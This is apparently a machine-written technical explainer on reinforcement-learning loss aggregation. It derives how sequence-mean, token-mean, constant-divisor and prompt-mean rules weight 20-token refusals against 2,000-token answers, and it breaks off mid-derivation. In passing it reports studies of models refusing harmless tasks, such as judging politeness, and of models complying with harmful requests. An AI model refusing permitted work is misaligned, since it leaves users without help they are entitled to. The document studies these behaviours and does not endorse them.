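# How loss aggregation changes the training weight of short refusals and long answers

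## Policy gradients for language models, and the short behaviours at issue

Loss aggregation is the step in training a language model that combines the losses of many tokens into the single number that the training software differentiates. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model writes by choosing one token after another. In reinforcement learning, developers sample responses from the model, score each one, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A single update can draw on hundreds of responses and a million tokens. The code adds up the token losses and divides by some number, and the choice of divisor affects how much each response counts.

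Suppose a team trains two copies of the same model with the same prompts, scoring and learning rate, changing only the line of code that aggregates the loss. The first run averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. The second adds up the loss over every token in the batch and divides by the total number of tokens. If a batch contains a 20-token refusal and a 2,000-token answer, the refusal's tokens carry half of the total weight in the first run and about 1% (20 parts in 2,020) in the second. In *Lecture 4* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows the competing versions as near-identical snippets of code and warns that the choice changes training more than one would expect.

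### From token probabilities to a gradient

Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the model itself, called the policy in reinforcement learning. The response is everything the model generates for the prompt, including any reasoning before the final answer.

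A reward $R(x,y)$ scores the whole response. A program may supply it by checking a mathematical result, or a second model trained on human preferences may. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$ over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum, since there are far too many responses. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round the problem. It rests on the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient into an average over responses that the model samples:

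$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

A policy gradient method samples a response, finds the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely, and moves the parameters along that direction in proportion to the reward.

Used raw, this estimate is very noisy. If every reward is positive, every sampled response gets a push upwards, and only the differences between the pushes carry information. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. Doing so leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

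$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

What remains, $R - b$, is the advantage: how much better a response scored than some reference level.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that became popular for training reasoning models, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the baseline is the group's mean reward:

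$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. (The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which scales all the responses to a prompt by the same factor.) The argument that subtracting a baseline $b$ does not bias the gradient assumes that $b$ does not depend on the response it is subtracted from, but a group mean includes that response's own reward. This violation is minor, because Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that multiplying $A_i$ by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the advantage measured against the mean of the *other* responses, which is unbiased.

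Let $\pi_{i,t}$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of response $i$, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. For a batch of $N$ responses, where response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, the estimated gradient is then

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{i,t}$$

The policy gradient is thus the advantage times the gradient of the response's log-probability. The log-probability gradient is a sum over tokens and is not divided by $T_i$.

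Suppose a group contains four responses to a request for help breaking into someone's email account: a 20-token refusal with reward 1 and three compliant answers of 2,000 tokens each with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so the refusal has an advantage of +0.75 and each answer has an advantage of −0.25. The refusal supplies 20 token terms with coefficient +0.75, and the answers together supply 6,000 with coefficient −0.25. These terms are vectors that differ in size and direction, so their counts do not show whether the refusal or the answers change the model more. If all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

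### The clipped surrogate

Neither GRPO nor its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), differentiates the log-probability directly. Generating responses is expensive, so developers like to take several updates from one batch, and after the first update the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this through a probability ratio, which compares the current model with the old one on each token:

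$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{i,t}}{\pi_{i,t}^{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\pi_{i,t}^{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the old model gave to the same token.

The loss of a single token, in GRPO's version, is

$$\ell_{i,t} = -\min\Big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big)$$

PPO has the same form, except that a second network estimates a separate advantage for each token. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, often 0.8 and 1.2. With those limits, a token's gradient drops to zero once its probability has risen by more than 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative. This guards against very large updates. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.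 The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

On the first update all of this machinery drops out. The current model and the old model are identical, so every ratio equals 1, which lies inside the clipping range, and the two terms inside the minimum are the same. The gradient of the ratio at that point is

$$\nabla_\theta \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_{i,t}}{\pi_{i,t}^{\text{old}}} = \rho_{i,t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{i,t} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{i,t}$$

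so lowering $\ell_{i,t}$ moves the parameters along $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{i,t}$. Summed over the tokens of the response, that is the policy gradient again.

The equivalence is exact only while the probability ratios equal 1. Lambert reports that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch, and the ratios drift away from 1 after the first. In some systems they start slightly off, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. Clipping then removes the gradient from some tokens. The divisor still scales the gradients of all the others, so the plain gradient is a fair guide to what aggregation does. GRPO's original objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, though many recipes for reasoning models omit it.

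### Why the code divides at all

The derivation averages over responses and sums over tokens. Working code usually divides by something more, and there are ordinary engineering reasons for it.

One reason to divide the summed loss is to control step size. A batch of 512 responses that average 2,000 tokens contains just over a million token terms. If the code only added them up, the size of each update would depend on the number of responses and their lengths, and a learning rate tuned for short answers could overshoot badly on long ones. Dividing by any fixed number solves the part of this problem that comes from the overall scale of the sum. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides by the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, and notes that other constants also work and change only the size of the gradient.

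A large batch rarely fits in the processors' memory at once, so the software handles it in pieces and adds up the gradients. Each piece needs a divisor chosen so that the pieces add up to the average the developer intended.

Responses differ in length, so software stores them as rows of a rectangular array, fills the short rows with padding, and uses a mask of ones and zeros to ignore the padding. The natural way to average a row is to divide by its number of real tokens, $T_i$. The divisor then depends on what the model wrote instead of being constant.

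Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divide each response's loss by its length, although the PPO objective as they write it has no such term. They suspect that this habit came from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining software packs text into rows of equal length, so averaging over each row divides every row's loss by the same number and helps numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same line of code divides their losses by different numbers. Lambert likewise attributes the divisor to common practice rather than a formal derivation.

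There are still reasons to keep it. An estimator that is correct on average can be noisy, and a plain sum lets a few very long responses dominate an update. Lambert says the choice depends on the training setup and reports that practitioners often use whichever method is most numerically stable or gives the least variable loss.

### Refusals, abstentions and clarifying questions

Refusals, abstentions and clarifying questions tend to be much shorter than the answers the model could give instead. In a refusal, the model declines to do what the user asked. In an abstention, it says that it does not know or that the question has no answer; some papers also call this a refusal. In a clarifying question, it asks for information it needs before it can answer.

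| Behaviour | Example | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with getting into someone else's email account." | 20 |
| Abstention | "I don't know what year that school opened, and any date I gave would be a guess." | 20 |
| Clarifying question | "Do you want the total for the calendar year or for the tax year?" | 15 |
| Long answer | A worked solution to a mathematics problem, or a full set of instructions | 2,000 |

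The counts are illustrative, and real responses vary a good deal. The refusal filter in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of tools for measuring bias, counts any response under 50 characters, or roughly ten tokens, as a refusal. Other refusals are longer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that most refusals in a safety training dataset open with a refusing phrase and then give a rationale. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) places responses on a scale that runs from direct refusal through explanation, redirection and partial compliance to full compliance, and a refusal that includes an explanation or redirection needs more words than a bare "no". Lambert puts the answers of reasoning models at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens on some problems, and if a model reasons at length before it declines, the whole response is long even if the refusal is one sentence.

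Refusals of any length are usually recognizable from their first few words. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) detects them by checking whether the response begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

Each of these behaviours can be right or wrong. Refusing is right when the request would cause serious harm, but current models do not always refuse such requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that the models complied 21% of the time (17% fully and 4% partially). Refusing a harmless request is a fault. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that decline to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language, a task meant to remove the harm. *No for Some, Yes for Others* reports false refusals on tasks as mild as judging whether a text is polite.

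A model should abstain if it would otherwise invent an answer, but not if it could have answered correctly. However, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports experiments in which users were more satisfied with hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, than with being told that the model could not answer. A reward model trained on ratings like these could give a correct abstention a negative advantage.

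A clarifying question is right when the request is incomplete or has two readings that lead to different answers. It wastes the user's time when the missing detail wouldn't change the answer or the user has already supplied it. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on non-compliance covers incomplete and indeterminate requests as well as unsafe ones, so a model that doesn't answer immediately is not necessarily failing.

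The divisor scales the advantage, whether it is positive or negative. In the email example, the refusal had an advantage of +0.75. If the prompt instead comes from a user who wants to recover their own account, and three helpful answers earn reward 1 while the same 20-token refusal earns 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the refusal's advantage is −0.75. A rule that doubles the weight on short responses doubles both the push towards the first refusal and the push away from the second. Whether the model ends up refusing more often, or at better moments, depends on the mix of prompts and on how well the reward separates the two cases.

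## The aggregation rules and what each gives a short response

The aggregation rules in common use all multiply each token's loss by a weight and add up the results:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ell_{i,t}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight given to every token of response $i$. It does not depend on the reward, which enters through the advantage inside $\ell_{i,t}$. A response of $T_i$ tokens has a total weight of $w_i T_i$, and its gradient share is that total divided by the total weight of the batch. This share does not account for the size of each token's own gradient.

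Four rules cover most published recipes. For a batch of $N$ responses to $P$ prompts, with equally many responses per prompt, they are:

| Rule | Per-token weight $w_i$ | Total weight $w_i T_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | $\dfrac{1}{N\,T_i}$ | $\dfrac{1}{N}$ |
| Token mean | $\dfrac{1}{\sum_{j} T_j}$ | $\dfrac{1}{N}\cdot\dfrac{T_i}{\bar T}$ |
| Constant divisor | $\dfrac{1}{N\,L}$ | $\dfrac{1}{N}\cdot\dfrac{T_i}{L}$ |
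| Prompt mean | $\dfrac{1}{P\,\sum_{j \in g} T_j}$ | $\dfrac{1}{N}\cdot\dfrac{T_i}{\bar T_g}$ |

In the table, $\bar T$ is the average response length in the batch, $L$ is a constant the developer sets in advance, $g$ is the group that response $i$ belongs to, and $\bar T_g$ is the average response length in that group.

Sequence mean gives every response the same total weight, whatever its length. The other rules make the total weight proportional to the response's length divided by the batch average length, a fixed number or the group average length. If a refusal is a hundredth as long as the average response in its batch, token mean gives it a hundredth of the total weight it would get under sequence mean.

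### A 20-token refusal beside a 2,000-token answer

Suppose the batch holds one prompt and two responses, a refusal of 20 tokens and an answer of 2,000. For the constant divisor, let $L$ be 4,000.

| Rule | Weight of each refusal token | Weight of each answer token | Refusal's gradient share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | 1/40 | 1/4,000 | 50% |
| Token mean | 1/2,020 | 1/2,020 | 1% |
| Constant divisor | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 | 1% |
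| Prompt mean | 1/2,020 | 1/2,020 | 1% |

Under sequence mean, a refusal token weighs 100 times as much as an answer token, but the refusal has a hundredth as many tokens, so the two responses have equal total weight. Switching to token mean cuts the weight of a refusal token by a factor of about 50 and roughly doubles the weight of an answer token.

The constant divisor keeps the one-to-one ratio of token mean but changes the overall scale. Its weights add up to about 0.25 in this example, compared with 1 for the other rules.

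The reported loss also depends on the rule. Lambert works through an example with two sequences of 5 and 10 tokens, whose token losses add up to 14 and 19. Sequence mean gives a batch loss of 2.35, token mean gives 2.2, and a constant divisor of 10 gives 1.65. If two runs use different rules, a lower loss curve in one is therefore not evidence that its model is better.

Under token mean, a refusal's weight also depends on the lengths of the other responses in the batch. If the answer in the example had 200 tokens, the refusal's share would be 9%, and if the answer had 20,000 tokens, it would be 0.1%. The weight of each refusal token would fall from 1/220 to 1/20,020. With a constant divisor, the shares would be the same, but the weight of each refusal token would stay at $1/(2L)$. With sequence mean, neither the refusal's weight nor its share would change.

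Prompt mean gives the same weights as token mean here only because the batch has a single prompt. If a second prompt has a 20-token refusal and a 180-token answer, token mean gives each refusal 0.9% of the weight. Prompt mean gives each prompt half the weight, so the refusal beside the 2,000-token answer gets 0.5% and the one beside the 180-token answer gets 5%.

The rules differ in the same way in real batches, which are much larger. In a batch of 512 responses that average 2,000 tokens, a 20-token refusal has about 0.2% of the weight under sequence mean and 0.002% under token mean.

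### Where each rule came from

Sequence mean came with GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, averages the token losses within each response and then over the group. It gives no reason for dividing by length, but its PPO objective also does so, and GRPO probably inherited the division from there. The PPO formula of Liu and colleagues has no such term. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, writes PPO as an expectation over a single token, which doesn't specify how to combine responses of different lengths.

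Lambert's intuitive argument for sequence mean is that developers care about outcomes, and each response is one outcome, however many tokens it takes. The rule also could not skew token weights as much in its first setting, because *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens. A token in a 20-token response could weigh at most about 51 times as much as a token in the longest possible response. *DAPO* allowed 20,480 tokens, which raises that limit to 1,024 times.

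*DAPO* introduced its token-level loss because sequence mean gives every response the same total weight, so each token of a very long response counts for little. According to the paper, the model then learns too little from the reasoning in good long answers, and training fails to suppress the gibberish and repetition that often appear in excessively long ones. In the paper's runs with sequence mean, response length and the randomness of the model's token choices both rose in a way the paper describes as unhealthy.

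The paper also states the principle that if a pattern of tokens raises or lowers the reward, training should reinforce or suppress it equally in short and long responses. The opening words "I'm sorry" should therefore get the same weight whether a refusal stops after 20 tokens or continues with an explanation to a total of 500. Under sequence mean, those words would get 25 times as much weight in the shorter refusal.

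*DAPO* bases its argument for giving long responses more influence entirely on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and refusals play no part in the argument. A response earns +1 if its final answer is right and −1 otherwise, so one that admitted it could not solve the problem would earn −1, the same as a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues derived the constant divisor differently. The policy gradient contains no division by response length, so they replaced GRPO's length divisor with a fixed token budget. They also argued that dividing by length makes wrong answers grow longer. They call the resulting method Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

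Let $\hat g$ be the policy gradient estimate from the previous section, which averages over responses and sums over tokens. On the first update from a batch, the constant divisor moves the parameters along $\hat g / L$, and token mean moves them along

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{\hat g}{\bar T}$$

For any given batch, the two rules produce gradients that point in the same direction but can differ in size, because $L$ is fixed and $\bar T$ depends on the length of the model's responses. Under token mean, a batch of short responses produces a larger gradient than it would with a fixed divisor, and a batch of long responses produces a smaller one. The average length of several hundred responses changes little from one step to the next, so the two rules are nearly equivalent over a short stretch of training, but they can diverge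 over a whole run. If the average response grows from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the weight of a refusal token falls to a quarter of its starting value under token mean and stays the same under the constant divisor.

The optimizer cancels part of this difference. *DAPO* used AdamW, a standard optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. A constant factor in the gradient therefore almost cancels, and a slowly changing one largely cancels, so the exact value of $L$ usually matters less than the raw gradient suggests. AdamW cannot cancel a difference in the gradient's direction, such as the one between sequence mean and token mean, because different responses dominate the sum under each rule.

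*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest statement of prompt mean. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. It calls sequence mean "sample average", prompt mean "prompt average" and token mean "token average". With prompt mean, each prompt contributes equally to the batch, and each token contributes equally within its prompt's group. Khatri and colleagues compared the three rules on mathematics problems and chose prompt mean for their own recipe, ScaleRL.

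Under token mean, a prompt that draws long answers has more influence than one in the same batch that draws short answers, even if the developer cares about both equally. Prompt mean removes this difference by giving each prompt equal weight. Within a group, it still weights each response by its length, so a refusal beside a 2,000-token answer gets 1% of the group's weight, the same as under token mean.

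### Names that cover more than one rule

The phrase "token-level loss" in a paper doesn't identify which divisor the code used. *DAPO* calls GRPO's rule "sample-level" and its own "token-level". In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define token aggregation as an average over all tokens in a group and describe it as the rule used in both DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Treating the two rules as the same is fair for a single group, since their gradients point in the same direction, but it hides the fact that only DAPO's divisor changes with the sampled lengths.

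The formula in *DAPO* caused a second confusion. Without the clipping, it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \rho_{i,t}\,A_i\right]$$

The divisor in DAPO's objective counts the tokens of the $G$ responses to one prompt, and the expectation then averages over prompts. Read literally, this is prompt mean. Khatri and colleagues also write that DAPO aggregates at the prompt level, although their survey of earlier work describes it as token-level.

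Software developers mostly took the other reading. Two training libraries, TRL and Swift, each have an option called `dapo` that uses token mean. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing papers in TRL, uses the option for a recipe that divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. Swift's *Loss Types* documentation gives a formula that divides by the number of tokens generated across all processes, which are the parallel workers that share the batch.

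The two readings differ in how many responses share a divisor. In *DAPO*'s experiments, each update used 512 responses, 16 for each prompt. A response shares its divisor with 15 others if the divisor covers one prompt's group, or with 511 others, most of them responses to unrelated problems, if it covers the whole update.

The name "GRPO" does not always refer to the same aggregation rule. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act over many steps in text games, puzzles and online shopping. Its overview of methods gives the token-mean formula under the plain name GRPO and labels the original sequence-mean version a variant. Its GRPO baseline already includes the switch to token mean that another paper may report as an improvement over "GRPO".

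Method names also cover changes other than the aggregation rule. Hugging Face lists five components of DAPO, including the token-level loss. The others change the clipping limits, the choice of prompts and the treatment of overlong responses. A comparison of DAPO with GRPO therefore shows the effect of aggregation only if everything else stayed the same.

Dr. GRPO drops both the length division and the division of advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, explains that the second division gives larger advantages to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request in one of 16 attempts, and only the refusal earns a reward of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage in the group by about 4.1. In a group with eight refusals and eight compliant answers,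 the multiplier is 2. Dropping the standard-deviation division therefore reduces the influence of prompts on which refusals are rare, and this effect is separate from the aggregation rule.

nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* tells users who want to run Dr. GRPO to choose the mode `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` and turn off both the standard-deviation division and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Choosing the mode alone gives the constant divisor without the rest of the method. The divisor must also stay the same throughout training, so verl's *Trainer Interface* advises setting it explicitly.

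The following table matches the four rules to the names that papers and libraries use for them.

| Rule | Other names |
|---|---|
| Sequence mean | Sample-level loss, sample average, sequence aggregation, per-sequence normalization; `seq-mean-token-mean` in verl, `grpo` in TRL |
| Token mean | Token-level loss, token average, token aggregation, per-token normalization; `token-mean` in verl, `dapo` in TRL and Swift |
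| Constant divisor | Fixed-length normalization, sometimes token aggregation; `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` in verl, `dr_grpo` in TRL |
| Prompt mean | Prompt average, prompt-level aggregation; DAPO's "token-level" formula when read literally |

The verl library has one more mode, `seq-mean-token-sum`, which Wang and colleagues list alongside the others. It sums the token losses in each response, then averages over responses. This is the same as using the constant divisor with $L = 1$.

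### GSPO's sequence-level ratio

"Sequence-level" can refer to the advantage, the probability ratio or the aggregation rule, and a method can treat each of them differently. In the original GRPO, all tokens of a response share one advantage, each token has its own probability ratio, and the aggregation rule is sequence mean.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO, changes the probability ratio. Instead of comparing the current model with the old one token by token, it computes a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

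$$s_i = \big(\rho_{i,1}\,\rho_{i,2}\cdots\rho_{i,T_i}\big)^{1/T_i}$$

The loss then clips this one number and averages over responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GSPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\Big(s_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big)$$

*HISPO* (2026) says the motivation for using one ratio per response is that token-by-token ratios and clipping are unstable in long responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a single ratio matches the reward more naturally, because the reward judges the response as a whole.

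The formula contains no sum over tokens and no explicit division by length, but the exponent $1/T_i$ has the same effect. Differentiating the ratio gives

$$\nabla_\theta s_i = \frac{s_i}{T_i}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The log-probability gradient is a sum over tokens, so GSPO as originally published multiplies each token's gradient by $s_i A_i/(N T_i)$. On the first update from a batch, $s_i$ equals 1 and the gradient is the same as that of GRPO with sequence mean. Hugging Face notes that GSPO therefore has an effect only once the model being trained differs from the one that generated the responses.

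Wang and colleagues keep GSPO's ratio but use a token-mean divisor. Their formula counts the response's clipped term once for each of its $T_i$ tokens and divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The factor $T_i$ cancels the $1/T_i$ from the exponent, which leaves a weight of $s_i/\sum_j T_j$ on each token. With ratios near 1, the 20-token refusal beside a 2,000-token answer has a gradient share of 50% in the original GSPO and 1% in this version. TRL has separate settings for the level of the ratio and the type of loss.

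Not every paper separates the aggregation rule from the importance ratio. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares a "token-level" with a "sequence-level" loss and gives each its own matching ratio, so any difference in performance could come from the divisor, the ratio or the clipping that goes with it. Khatri and colleagues write GSPO's ratio without the exponent, and on that definition the gradient would not be divided by length at all.

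GSPO's clipping can also affect short responses, independently of any divisor. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing the original experiments allow the ratio to fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004, compared with the 0.2 common in GRPO. Suppose a 20-token refusal has a positive advantage, and an update makes one of its tokens 1% more likely and leaves the rest unchanged. The geometric mean of its token ratios rises to about 1.0005, which exceeds the limit, so the entire refusal stops contributing to the gradient. The same change to one token of a 2,000-token answer raises its ratio only to 1.000005. In practice an update changes many tokens at once, but random rises and falls cancel more completely over 2,000 tokens than over 20, so limits this narrow would tend to clip short responses sooner.

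## Three senses of weight, and the push on the decision to refuse

Critics of aggregation rules make two complaints about length that seem contradictory but are both correct. *EviRover* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to search for visual evidence, rejects token mean because it weights a response in proportion to its length, leaving short responses with little influence. The case for Dr. GRPO, as summarized in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that sequence mean underweights the tokens of long responses. The first complaint is about the weight of a whole response, and the second is about the weight of each token. Neither weight determines whether a model ends up refusing more often.

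The word "weight" covers at least three things. For a 20-token refusal beside a 2,000-token answer, they come out as follows:

| Sense of weight | Definition | Sequence mean | Token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token weight | Coefficient on one token's loss, before the advantage | A refusal token gets 100 times as much as an answer token | Equal |
| Gradient share | Per-token weight times length, as a fraction of the batch total | 50% for the refusal | 1% for the refusal |
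| Push on the decision | Expected change in the tendency to refuse rather than answer, at the point where the two diverge | Depends on the rewards and on how often the model refuses | Depends on the same things |

The claim that token mean underweights refusals rests on gradient share. Fan and colleagues write the token-mean gradient as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}\, A_i\, \bar g_i$$

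where $\bar g_i$ is the average of the token gradients in response $i$. They compare this to drawing responses with probability proportional to their length, and work out how many responses effectively contribute to an update:

$$N_\text{eff} = \frac{\big(\sum_i T_i\big)^2}{\sum_i T_i^2}$$

For eight refusals of 20 tokens and eight answers of 2,000 tokens, the formula gives 8.2 instead of 16, close to the 8 it would give for the answers alone.

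The algebra is right, but $\bar g_i$ averages over all the tokens in a response, which reduces the weight of the token that decides whether to refuse. If that is the first token, it has a weight of 1/20 in the refusal's average and 1/2,000 in the answer's. Multiplying each average by the response's length cancels this reduction, so both first tokens have the same coefficient in the update, $1/\sum_j T_j$. The answer's other 1,999 tokens account for nearly all of its 99% share, and they mostly affect how the model answers.

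*What Broke & Why* blames token mean for rewarding length, recommends sequence mean as the cure, and says that Dr. GRPO was built to remove this same bias. However, Dr. GRPO removes the length divisor used in sequence mean, and its gradients point in the same direction as token mean's, so it would share any directional bias that token mean has.

### The gradient of expected reward as a benchmark

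Calling a response underweighted assumes there is a correct weight. Training is supposed to raise expected reward, so the obvious standard is the gradient of expected reward, which has no division by length. The constant divisor matches this gradient up to a fixed scale factor, and token mean matches it up to a factor that varies with the average length in the batch.

That variation makes token mean slightly biased, because batches with many refusals get larger steps, but the effect is small in a large, varied batch. Sequence mean multiplies each response's contribution by its own $1/T_i$, which can make the gradient point in an entirely different direction.

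The intuition behind sequence mean was that each response is one outcome and should count once. The exact gradient already counts each response once. Lambert describes a "bandit" view of language-model training, in which the whole response is a single action with a single reward, so each sampled response contributes one advantage times the gradient of one log-probability, however many tokens it has.

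He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ΔL Normalization*, are less critical of sequence mean. They calculate that its expected gradient is the true gradient multiplied by the average of $1/T_i$, so it would point in the right direction and only shrink as responses grow longer. This treats the lengths as fixed numbers, unrelated to whether the model refuses or answers. If refusals have 20 tokens and answers have 2,000, length depends on which one the model produces, so $1/T_i$ cannot be factored out of the expectation.

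Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, derives the missing term. With the mean reward $J$ as the baseline,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{T}(R-J)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{T}\Big]\nabla_\theta J + \nabla_\theta \operatorname{Cov}\Big(\tfrac{1}{T},\,R\Big)$$

The first term on the right matches He and colleagues' result. The second pushes the model toward shorter responses when it earns reward and longer ones when it doesn't. The lowest-variance form of the method they propose also weights responses in proportion to $1/T_i$. It rescales the total, but a refusal token still gets 100 times the weight of an answer token.

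### A choice between refusing and answering

How much the extra term matters depends on the situation. The simplest case has two outcomes. This case and a later one with three outcomes are the main worked cases here. Both are calculations from the definitions with assumed numbers, not results from a published paper or measurements of a trained model.

Suppose the model refuses with probability $p$ and answers with probability $1-p$. A single logit $z$ sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Refusing earns $D$ more reward than answering, and $D$ is negative if answering is better. Each refusal token has weight $w_r$ and each answer token has weight $w_a$, both without the factor $1/N$ that all responses share.

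With the mean reward as the baseline, a refusal has advantage $(1-p)D$ and an answer has advantage $-pD$. Raising $z$ increases the log-probability of refusing at rate $1-p$ and changes the log-probability of answering at rate $-p$. The expected push on $z$ adds up both outcomes, each multiplied by how often it occurs:

$$p \cdot w_r(1-p)D\cdot(1-p) \;+\; (1-p)\cdot w_a(-pD)\cdot(-p) \;=\; p(1-p)\,D\,\big[(1-p)\,w_r + p\,w_a\big]$$

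Everything except $D$ is positive, so the push always has the same sign as $D$. If refusing earns more reward, the model learns to refuse more under any aggregation rule. Unequal weights change only how fast it learns. With equal weights, the bracket reduces to $w$, and the remaining factor $p(1-p)D$ is the exact gradient.

The table gives the value of the bracket for 20-token refusals and 2,000-token answers. The token-mean column assumes that every prompt in the batch presents the same choice with the same odds.

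| How often the model refuses | Sequence mean | Constant divisor ($L$ = 2,000) | Token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0495 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 0.0253 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 99% | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0251 |

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same at 1% and at 99%, so those two rows differ only because of the bracket. Under sequence mean, a model that refuses 99% of the time changes about 50 times more slowly than one that refuses 1% of the time. A model that wrongly refuses almost every harmless question about medication has to learn mainly from the rare occasions when it answers, and sequence mean gives the opening token of each of those answers a weight of 1/2,000. A model that makes the opposite mistake, answering almost every request it should refuse, improves quickly because its rare refusals have a weight of 1/20 per token.

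Token mean has the reverse asymmetry in this artificial batch. When nearly every response is a refusal, the total number of tokens is small, so each token weighs more. In a mixed batch, responses to other prompts keep the average length roughly steady, so token mean behaves much like the constant divisor. Apart from overall scale, neither gives refusals a smaller push than the exact gradient does.

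Another slowdown affects every aggregation rule. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at even odds to 0.0099 when $p$ is 1% or 99%, a 25-fold drop. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) studies the general problem. When a model almost always picks one action, both the expected gradient and its random variation are close to zero, so moving away from a bad action takes a great many updates. Changing the divisor does not remove this slowdown, but sequence mean makes it worse for a model stuck on refusing.

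Schwab proves a broader version of the two-outcome result for rewards of 0 and 1. If all successful responses have one weight and all failed responses have another, the expected update is the true gradient multiplied by the bracket above, which is positive. The proof holds however the model's parameters determine its choices. A difference in length between good and bad responses therefore cannot by itself reverse the direction of training.

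### What the baseline does

The calculation assumed that the baseline was the mean reward for the prompt. For an arbitrary baseline $b$, and rewards $R_r$ for refusing and $R_a$ for answering, the push is

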